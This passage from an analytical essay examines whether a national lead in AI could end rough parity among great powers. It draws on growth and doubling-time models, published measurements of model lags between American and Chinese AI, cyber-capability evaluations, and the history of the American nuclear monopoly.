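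This dispute matters for the five-actor rule because post-1815 Europe is its best-known example. All five great powers of 1815 were still great powers in 1914, as the rule would predict. But neither Slantchev nor Schroeder attributes much of the peace of the first decades to there being five powers. Slantchev attributes it to a particular division of territory, which five other states might not have, and Schroeder to habits learned in more than twenty years of war.

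The Crimean War of 1853 to 1856 shows how readmission can fail even when the loser remains strong. Russia kept nearly all its territory and its rank as a great power, but the victors forbade it to keep a navy on the Black Sea. Schroeder stressed how little the war spread. Britain and France tried to draw in the neutral states, but only Sardinia joined them. Slantchev stressed that Russia then wanted to overturn the peace and stopped protecting the settlement of 1815. It cooperated with France, stood aside while France and Prussia defeated Austria in separate wars, and repudiated the Black Sea terms in 1870, during the Franco-Prussian War.

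## How a lead in AI could end rough parity

Qin and Napoleon approached half of all power by conquering their neighbours, which took years and gave other states warning. A lead in AI could take a state past half without conquest, if its economy or weapons improved fast enough. The other powers would then have to decide whether to unite against a country that had not attacked anyone.

### What makes an advantage decisive

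In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term decisive strategic advantage for technological and other advantages great enough to make "complete world domination" possible. How great they must be depends on the rivals. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines the term as the ability to get one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely, without mentioning conquest. Both definitions describe an ability that a government might choose never to use.

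Being first does not enable a state to dominate its rivals. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States launched its own less than four months later. A state can also stay ahead for decades without gaining that ability, as the United States did economically throughout the Cold War.

Even a monopoly on a powerful weapon may not end rough parity. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe in those years. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, participants disagreed about whether the American advantage had been decisive. One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its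 territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities would probably not have crippled it.

A state can also end rough parity without gaining a decisive advantage. With 51% of all power, it would be stronger than the others combined, but even if combat decisiveness (m) were 4, it would have only a 54% chance of beating them together. Conversely, a state with 20% of all power on paper could dominate the rest if it could switch off their weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says a decisive advantage could move international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy".

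### Four routes

The least violent route is economic growth. If AI could do most kinds of work, a country could use its output to build more computers and robots, whose labour would produce more output. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued that explosive growth could widen the differences between countries' growth rates, letting one country outgrow another sooner. They added that a leader might make a temporary advantage permanent by securing scarce minerals or sites for power stations before others saw their importance.

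A state could also use AI to speed up AI research, which would strengthen it along every other route. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's systems, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies currently employ thousands. The paper also warns that a state might use such an acceleration to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

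Faster research could produce more effective weapons and sensors. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, asked what would happen if AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. Ten years at that pace would equal a century of progress, and navies might then be able to find submarines that rely on staying hidden. Defences could also improve. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a scenario in which robot factories build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

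The last route is to disable rivals' forces or networks, most likely through cyber attacks. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that such an attack can give the attacker control of the forces it disables. Among five equal powers, a leader that disabled three rivals' forces would only match the remaining one, while a leader that captured two rivals' forces would have 60% of the total. Having more rivals adds little protection if they all run the same software, because one flaw could expose all of them.

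### How many doublings a leader needs

The following figures are illustrations, because nobody can measure national power precisely enough to apply them directly. Suppose that every rival follows the leader's path with a lag of L, the time it needs to reach the capability the leader has now. If capability doubles every D, the leader has

2^(L/D)

times the capability of each rival. A lag of one year and a doubling time of six months, for example, give the leader a ratio of 4.

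A leader facing equally strong rivals holds half of the total strength when it is as strong as all of them combined. With four rivals, it must be four times as strong as each, which takes two doublings from parity. If AI makes the leader's weapons more effective but not more numerous, Lanchester's square law implies that they must be 16 times as effective as the rivals' weapons to beat all four together, which takes four doublings.

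| Number of powers | Doublings to reach half of the total | Doublings in weapon effectiveness to match united rivals, square law | Lag that gives the leader half, if capability doubles yearly | The same lag, if capability doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 months | 3 months |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 24 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 38 months | 9.5 months |
| 20 | 4.2 | 8.5 | 51 months | 13 months |

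Going from five powers to ten adds only about 1.2 doublings to the first threshold, because the number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the number of rivals. If capability doubles every year, the rivals can fall 14 months further behind before the leader has half of total capability. If it doubles every three months, they can fall only three and a half months further behind.

Faster progress can therefore cancel the effect of having more members. If the doubling time halves, the number of rivals has to be squared, from 4 to 16, to keep the same margin. If the doubling time halves again, the system needs 256 rivals.

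The gap between the leader and its nearest rival matters more than the number of rivals. A rival half a doubling behind has 71% of the leader's capability. Eleven rivals each four doublings behind have 69% combined, and they would have to act together to use it. One strong rival may therefore keep the leader below half more reliably than many weak ones.

Under this formula, a fixed lag does not by itself increase the leader's relative advantage. As long as capability keeps doubling at the same rate, L and D stay constant, and so does the ratio. The absolute gap grows every year, but a state with twice its rival's power today will still have twice its rival's power in ten years.

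### When one state grows faster than the rest

The leader does pull away if its growth rate is higher than everyone else's. Suppose A starts with a share s of all power and grows at a continuous rate gA, while all the others grow at gB. A reaches half when its power equals theirs combined:

s·e^(gA·t) = (1 − s)·e^(gB·t), so t = ln((1 − s)/s) / (gA − gB).

A power that starts with 20% of the total and doubles every year, while the rest grow by 3% a year, reaches half of the total in about 2.1 years. If it starts with 10%, as one of ten equals, it takes about 3.3 years. At more familiar rates, such as 5% a year against 3%, the power with 20% would need about 70 years. Other states would have decades to adjust, and its faster growth might well end before it got there.

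This formula also uses the logarithm of the starting share, but a very small share can still be a serious obstacle. Grace's reading group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output. A 10,000-fold increase is more than 13 doublings, while a state with a fifth of all power needs only two doublings relative to the others.

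Christiano also described how a company could become dominant quickly, without gradual growth. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable than other resources, a company that had 0.01% of the world's resources by the old valuation might have 90% by the new one. He thought this fairly unlikely, because others could see the change coming and prepare for it, and he considered governments more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to lose their own to it.

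### Why acceleration matters

If growth in AI capability accelerates, a rival can stay six months behind the leader and still fall further behind in relative terms. If the leader's capability doubled once in the last six months, the leader is twice as capable as the rival. If it doubled six times, the leader is 64 times as capable.

Bostrom gave an example in which AI takes a year to go from human level to far beyond it. After nine months, the AI's own work drives most of its further improvement, and it gets the rest of the way in three more months. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its closest rival reached the nine-month point.

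*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a similar path mathematically, over the 18 months between AI systems that automate machine-learning engineering and systems that surpass human scientists in every field. The leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance and about 3 to cover the second. A rival following the same path six months later would therefore still be in the first half when the leader finished.

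Gan's model also shows that a follower six months behind may need more or less than six months to catch up. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's discoveries, but it has less to absorb as the gap closes. In Gan's main example, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from absorption and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Gan chose these figures to illustrate a scenario and did not estimate them from the capabilities of actual countries.

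Whether AI research would accelerate this much is uncertain. In Chan and colleagues' framing, the answer depends on r, a measure of the returns to research effort. Better AI systems do more research, but each further improvement becomes harder to find. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added research, and progress slows after full automation. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates.

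They cited estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A six-month lag would then equal five years of progress at today's pace.

But the estimates rest on limited data, and other obstacles could slow progress even if r is above 1. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if their experiments must grow in proportion to the largest AI systems, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not sustain an acceleration. Some research tasks may also be hard to automate, and training a large system can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues thought that AI might overcome these obstacles but called the evidence preliminary and mixed.

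### Kokotajlo's case for a decisive lead without a sudden leap

A common reply to Bostrom is that AI progress will be gradual and shared among many competitors, so the others will always be close enough to the leader to combine against it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted that progress would be gradual but still put the chance that a single AI project would become able to dominate the world at 30% or more. He assumed, following Christiano's description, that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed.

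Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, began by claiming that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead should be enough when progress is ten times as fast, and about four months when it is a hundred times as fast. Leads of this size do occur. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States.

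Kokotajlo used a simple model to show that a project could gain such a lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Every project can use published ideas, but only the leader can use the ideas it keeps secret, so it can have more ideas available than any rival even if it produces only a small share of them. He expected secrecy to hold for long enough because leaks and spying depend on people, who would not work 10 or 100 times as fast. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy leaked much more than a single project would.

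The other projects could respond by pooling their research. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than an ordinary trade embargo, because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people who work together in person. He also pointed out that a successful coalition would be a project that might gain a decisive lead. The five-actor rule would still face the original problem, because the coalition's members would have to trust whoever controlled the shared system.

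Kokotajlo later withdrew part of the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a project is three years ahead and everyone begins to innovate ten times as fast, its rivals can develop the same ideas in about four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need ten times as many secret ideas, which he considered almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

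He compared the projects to two cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If each relies on its own engine, the distance between them grows but the second stays three seconds behind. If 90% of their acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both equally, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. The wind stands for published discoveries, which help every project.

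The correction is damaging for a small project that depends on other people's discoveries, but it matters less for an actor that produces much of the world's progress itself. Kokotajlo still thought that if a takeoff lasted several years, a corporation that began it with 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably gain a decisive advantage. He also quoted Christiano as agreeing that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

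How much progress developers share therefore matters a great deal. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) presents a model in which developers with modest budgets eventually catch up because better chips and algorithms benefit everyone. If the leading companies kept their improvements secret, catching up would take much longer, though it would still happen eventually as long as some progress was shared. A state that had fallen behind could lose its independence before then.

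### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could also try to win by growth alone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the researcher Tom Davidson, examined this possibility and left out military intervention. Davidson argued that advanced AI could make growth superexponential, which means that the growth rate itself keeps rising. He used the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

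in which Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. A country's growth rate is then proportional to its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose that one country's output is 2 and another's is 1, and that they start by growing at 6% and 3% a year. The larger country has twice the smaller one's output at first, 3.5 times as much after ten years and 11 times as much after fifteen. (The formula gives infinite output soon after that, so it can describe only a limited period.)

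Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output and the other countries produce the remaining 75%. If the others formed a trading bloc, they would outgrow the United States. One country can therefore outgrow the rest only if it first produces more than half of world output or if the others fail to trade with one another. Trade among the others limits the leader in the way a military alliance does under rough parity.

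Davidson thought that a leader in AI might well come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculated that a comparable rise would give the United States about 70%. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, a ratio of 25 to 75 would become 200 to 75. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs, but the leader's share would stay the same if every country's output fell to a third of its earlier level.

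Davidson found the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. Followers can copy methods that the leader had to discover. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are, so many of the new machines would be built and used outside the United States. Davidson concluded that the leading country could probably outgrow the others, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thought a bloc of American allies acting against authoritarian states, or a small group that had seized power, was more likely to make that effort.

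He also considered whether the members of a winning bloc would fear one another. If 51 out of 100 equal participants outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Acemoglu and colleagues used similar reasoning in their model of ruling circles. But a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and a single country would not have this problem as long as its government could prevent a breakaway.

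An economic lead might also become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that used a temporary lead to seize resources in space could keep its advantage after its rivals matched its technology. Davidson left open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

He imagined a single company with $1 trillion worth of factories and machines that could build copies of themselves, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. But he estimated that capital would double about once a year soon after human-level AI arrived, so the company would need more than eight years to catch up with the rest of the world. He therefore thought this unlikely, though he later added that a burst of progress in AI software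 would make it more plausible.

In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo disputed that copying by other countries would stop the leader from pulling ahead. If the leader advanced at 100 times the normal speed, he argued, human engineers elsewhere would still need months to take its products apart and learn how to make them, and by then the products would be obsolete. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, and that he saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying. They disagreed largely about how good the followers' AI would be. Davidson accepted that in a very fast takeoff, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that copying might then be too slow.

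Kokotajlo believed that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the world with a lead of this kind if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He conceded that the United States would catch up quickly if it had more than ten times Israel's computing power. Davidson doubted that factories and machines would multiply fast enough within those six months. He also thought that firms with skills the leader needed, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of advanced chipmaking machines, might hold out for a better offer from the follower.

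### Benchmarks are not power

All these calculations concern doublings of power, which are different from doublings on an AI benchmark. According to Chan and colleagues, in 2023 the best AI systems could complete only research tasks that take human experts seconds, and by 2026 they could complete some that take hours to days. An increase from 30 seconds to eight hours is about ten doublings. In the formula for equal rivals, ten doublings of power would let one state outweigh a thousand others, but no state became a thousand times as powerful in those three years.

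AI may affect only part of a state's power. Suppose each of five states has 100 units of power, 10 of which depend on AI. If the leader doubles the part that depends on AI, its total rises only to 110. To match the other four combined, it needs 400 units, so that part must grow 31-fold, from 10 to 310. That takes about five doublings, compared with two if all its power depended on AI.

Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the United States had more than five million specialised AI chips, which could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. But this output had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because AI was not capable enough or because nobody had found the right way to use it. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom they interviewed, said that AI's military impact would depend mainly on how well armed forces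 absorbed it. A state could therefore lead on every benchmark and still lose much of its advantage to a rival that put slightly older systems to use sooner.

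## How large AI leads are now, and whether they would be decisive

By most measurements from 2026, the best American AI models are four to eight months ahead of their closest followers. The American lead in computing power is far larger. In 2025 the United States had about three times as much as all other countries combined. That puts one state past half of the total by computing power, although no state is close to half by the lead in models.

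### Leads between models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models held first place between then and June 2026, each for less than 100 days and for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch treats any increase in the top score as a change of leader, so some of these changes may be noise. In its mid-2026 figures, GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were 0.3 points apart, and the uncertainty in each score was several points.

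Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. They thought the true lag was probably longer, because companies also have unreleased closed models. The average gap in scores was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points is almost seven months of progress. The same index can therefore give a lead of four months or almost seven, depending on how one converts scores into time.

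The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026. On nine benchmarks, including two with non-public tasks, CAISI found the model about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. The eight-month estimate is probably more accurate, because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving.

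In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and put two Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The newest figure is from November 2026, when Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported Epoch's estimate of six to seven months and warned that the lag might grow to nine.

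| Follower | Compared with | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models since January 2026 | Best closed models | 4 months on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5, overall | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2, overall | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch's estimate, in Ahmed |

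Some analysts give the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3%. Such percentages tend to shrink as models approach a perfect score. If one model solves 97% of a test and another 94%, they are 3 points apart, but the second fails twice as often.

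Models that are close on average can also differ greatly in one particular skill. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked third in the world on a general index when it came out in July 2026, but it did much worse in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The two institutes asked models to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models managed to run code of their choice on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, although it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. A country whose models are only a few months behind can therefore still lack a weapon that the leader has.

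### Shares of computing power

The American share of computing power comes from Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, for the Council on Foreign Relations. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, which measures the large groups of specialised chips that train and run AI. China had 15%. If these shares were shares of power, rough parity would already be gone, and no other country would be an essential actor in the formal sense, because no coalition without the United States could reach half. (The figures are more than a year old, and owners do not have to disclose their clusters, so any count is incomplete.)

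Model lags, by contrast, suggest that the lead would not be decisive. If capability doubles every year, the lag formula gives a leader four months ahead 1.3 times the capability of each follower, and a leader eight months ahead 1.6 times. In a system of five powers, the leader would need four times the capability of each follower. The other powers can also download open-weight models, which keeps them about as close to the leader as China is, provided they have the computers to run them.

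Model quality limits what each copy of a model can do, and computing capacity limits how many copies can work at once, but neither is the same as a country's power. Pruet and colleagues left open whether a country with ten times as much AI computing as its adversary would make scientific discoveries decisively faster. They suggested tracking how much AI output each country can sustain and how long its government would need to redirect the country's computers to national purposes in an emergency. Most American AI chips belong to private companies that use them to serve customers, so a rival with fewer chips but quicker control over them could do better in the first weeks of a crisis than expected from its share of the chips.

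How much the American share of computing matters depends on how much of national power comes from AI. Suppose the United States has 75% of the power that depends on AI computing and 25% of everything else, which is about its share of world output. If AI computing accounts for a tenth of all power, the American share of the total is 30%. It reaches 50% only if AI computing accounts for half of all power. No country's armed forces or economy depend on AI that much today, so how far one country's models lag behind another's is probably the better guide to the present balance of power. Shares of computing may become the better guide if AI takes over much of the work that people now do.

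Using AI widely could also matter more than having the best model. The London research institute Chatham House divided the AI race into three parallel contests: to develop the most advanced systems, to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. It thought China and smaller countries were better placed in the last two than in the first.

It is also unclear whether to count countries or companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasted three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. Segal described the American companies as powerful geopolitical actors and saw no settled balance between them and their government. Suppose three American companies each had 25% of the world's computing power, China had 15%, and the owners of the remaining 10% acted together. All five actors would be essential, because any two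 of the companies would have exactly half and would need any one of the others for a majority. If Washington controlled the companies, however, the United States would be a single dominant power with 75%. Washington probably would control them in a great war, since they have no armies and their data centres are within its reach.

### Whether the leads will widen

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, could turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that it "is starting to happen across the industry". Cunningham and colleagues concluded the same month that these feedback loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic also published a system card (a developer's assessment of a model) that month, in which it reported no sustained doubling of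 its own pace of progress.

These statements are compatible, because AI can make research faster without making each gain larger than the last. Even a speed-up well short of a doubling would matter if only the leader had it. Suppose a company starts six months ahead and then works one and a half times as fast as its rival. After a year it has made 18 months of progress at the old pace while the rival has made 12, so its lead has grown from six months to twelve. However, followers may well get some of the same benefit. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted in May 2026 that Chinese developers also say their models are speeding up their research.

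Epoch's top score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, which counts against the view that progress has already begun to accelerate. Models' capabilities could still be growing rapidly, because a fixed number of points may represent a proportional gain. On CAISI's scale, for example, every 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. A feedback loop that started in mid-2026 would also barely show in the data yet.

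Measurements disagree on how the gap between countries has changed. CAISI found it widening, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis showed it roughly constant. The Decoder, which reported both, remarked that CAISI probably has a political agenda. AISI found a narrowing gap in cyber skills but warned that open-weight models might not match the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Kimi K3's results three months later suggest that it had not matched them. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By mid-September, when that article appeared, Kimi K3 had dropped from third place to ninth.

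The outcome depends partly on how easily followers can copy the leader. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Ahmed expects the lag to grow, partly because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. Copiers can also learn only from answers they can obtain. American companies try to stop their public models from helping with cyber attacks, so rivals may find that skill harder to copy than skill in mathematics. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weakness in developing attacks.

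If the leads widen, there may be two AI powers instead of one. Segal described the AI world as bipolar. In 2024 American developers produced forty notable models, Chinese developers fifteen and European developers three. Segal thought that middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union might never catch up if the best models kept requiring enormous resources and also began to improve themselves. The five-actor rule would then fail even if neither leader could defeat the other, because the remaining states would be too weak to tip the balance between them.

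### How a lead might win a war

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), James Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, considered whether advanced AI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". Their example was a cyber capability that could find and exploit an enemy's weaknesses so well that the enemy could not strike back in kind. They said governments should prepare for this possibility, but did not claim it was likely.

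There is more evidence about software flaws than about any other part of this scenario. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. A state that had found so many flaws first and kept them secret would have had many ways into other countries' systems. But these organisations were looking for flaws to repair, and attackers can no longer use a flaw once it is repaired. The simulated networks in AISI's tests also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so success there is weak evidence about attacks on well-guarded military systems.

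Autonomous weapons could give a state that leads in AI a larger force. If drones can fly and choose targets without a human operator for each one, the size of a force depends less on how many people a state can recruit and train and more on how many machines it can build. Under Lanchester's square law, doubling the number of machines strengthens a force more than doubling the effectiveness of each. Ukraine has shown that cheap unmanned weapons can offset a larger conventional force. It had almost no navy left after the Russian invasion of 2022, but its missiles and explosive boats drove most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from the western part of the sea.

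Pruet and colleagues described how a modest AI lead could have large effects. Some military moves look attractive at first but turn out badly several decisions later, as can happen when an army rearranges its supply lines. If one side can reliably foresee the consequences of ten decisions and the other can foresee only six, the first can set traps that the second will not recognise. The advantage may appear suddenly, because looking further ahead does not help until it reveals a trap that the opponent cannot see.

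### What a leader still has to do

Mitre and Predd also wrote that, outside rare cases such as nuclear weapons, technological breakthroughs have seldom had an immediate and decisive effect on the military balance, and that an institution's ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than being first. In May 1940, for example, France and Britain together had more tanks than Germany, and some of the French ones had better guns and armour. But Germany concentrated its tanks in armoured divisions, put radios in them and won in six weeks.

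A state must also build what its AI designs. Suppose developing a new weapon takes four years, and producing it in large numbers and training people to use it takes six more. If AI makes development ten times as fast, the total falls from ten years to 6.4, because production and training take as long as before. A research lead of a few months would then give only a small lead in deployed weapons. This limit weakens if AI can also build and run factories, but that would require robots in numbers that no country has.

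A long war would also work against the leader. The First World War lasted more than four years and the Second World War six. A follower that stays eight months behind would fight the second year of such a war with better models than the leader had at the start. The follower may also steal models it cannot develop. A spy who copies a model's file gets the whole model, though not the computers needed to run it on a large scale.

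Followers' models can also be cheaper. An attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. Repetition helps a weaker model only with steps it can sometimes complete, so it would not have helped Kimi K3 much in the 41 browser cases, where it never gained full control.

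### Secure retaliation

A state has secure retaliation if it can inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing the attack. Such a state does not need allies to survive, so rough parity matters less to it. France, with a small share of the world's power, can threaten to destroy the cities of a much stronger state. Kaplan's unit veto system, in which any state can destroy any other, is the extreme case.

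In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examined whether AI could take this ability away. AI might help an attacker locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, disrupt the communications through which leaders order a strike, or shoot down the missiles that survive. They concluded that even very capable AI would struggle to do these things well enough, because oceans are large and noisy, defenders can respond with decoys and more weapons, and no attacker can rehearse the complete operation against a real enemy. They also thought the fear of losing a deterrent might make nuclear rivalry more dangerous even if the deterrent remained secure.

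The attacker's main difficulty is that it has to succeed almost every time. The next table shows the chance of destroying every weapon in a nuclear force, assuming that each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | 10 weapons | 100 weapons | 300 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

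An attacker that destroys each of 300 weapons with 99% probability would still expect three to survive, and each of those could destroy a city. Having more weapons protects a nuclear force, but having more states may not protect a balance of power in the same way, because the states have to agree on a common strategy.

AI threatens this arithmetic mainly by undermining the assumption that weapons survive or fail independently of one another. One flaw in a command network might disable many missiles at once, and one new kind of sensor might reveal every submarine. Pruet and colleagues noted that three NATO countries and Russia treat hard-to-find submarines as a central part of their deterrent. Governments have prepared for some such failures. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister telling their commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, so cutting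 their communications would not necessarily prevent retaliation. A state that relied on a single type of weapon and a single network would have much less protection.

A secure ability to retaliate also protects only some states, and only from some dangers. Of the five largest national economies, Germany and Japan have no nuclear weapons and depend on the United States for nuclear protection. Even a nuclear power can hardly threaten to destroy a rival's cities over a trade embargo or a cyber attack on its banks, because the rival could destroy its cities in return. A leader in AI might therefore gain control over much of the world without forcing a nuclear power to choose between surrender and retaliation. The nuclear states would survive, but they might lose much of their influence elsewhere.

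### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States did not dominate the Soviet Union during its four-year nuclear monopoly, partly because its arsenal was small. By official figures released later, it had 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In early 1947 none was assembled and ready for use. In the middle of 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, the air force had only about thirty bombers equipped to carry atomic bombs. Washington sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry atomic bombs, and the blockade went on until May 1949.

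That month, a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated what the existing war plan would achieve. It expected atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut the country's industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee did not think the attacks alone would make the Soviet Union surrender or prevent its army from advancing into western Europe. The Soviet Union had no nuclear deterrent, but it could retaliate by occupying countries that the United States wanted to protect.

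Copying then ended the American nuclear monopoly earlier than US intelligence expected. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the Manhattan Project, had passed the design of the Nagasaki bomb to the Soviet Union, which based its first bomb closely on it. In July 1949, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested it on 29 August 1949.

The American nuclear monopoly supports most of the doubts about whether an AI lead would be decisive. It lasted four years, but it was not decisive while the weapons were few, the means of delivering them were limited and the Soviet Union could strike back in another way. An eight-month lead in AI models looks small by comparison, and China already has the nuclear deterrent that the Soviet Union lacked at the time.

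But a lead in AI could be much more useful than the lead in atomic bombs was, because AI may help to improve and produce AI, whereas bombs could not help to design better bombs or build more bombers. A developer can also copy a finished model as often as its computers allow, while the American arsenal took four years to grow from 2 bombs to 170. If AI also made research ten times as fast, an eight-month lead would equal nearly seven years of research at the earlier speed, more than the four years between the first American and Soviet bombs.

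A lead in AI is also harder to use for threats than the atomic bomb was. After Hiroshima, every government knew what the bomb could do. A state that wants to coerce others with secret cyber weapons may have to reveal enough about them to be believed, and its rivals can then fix the flaws the weapons depend on. The state may therefore gain more by using its advantage without warning than by threatening to use it.

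The years from 1945 to 1949 are also weak evidence of what a government bent on domination could have done, because the United States did not attempt it. It cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million by the middle of 1947, and it built up its nuclear arsenal slowly. The Harmon committee's estimates suggest that the United States still lacked the means to dominate in 1949, but they apply to the force it had chosen to build, and a government with other aims would have built a larger one.

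## What an AI advantage does to the reasons for restraint

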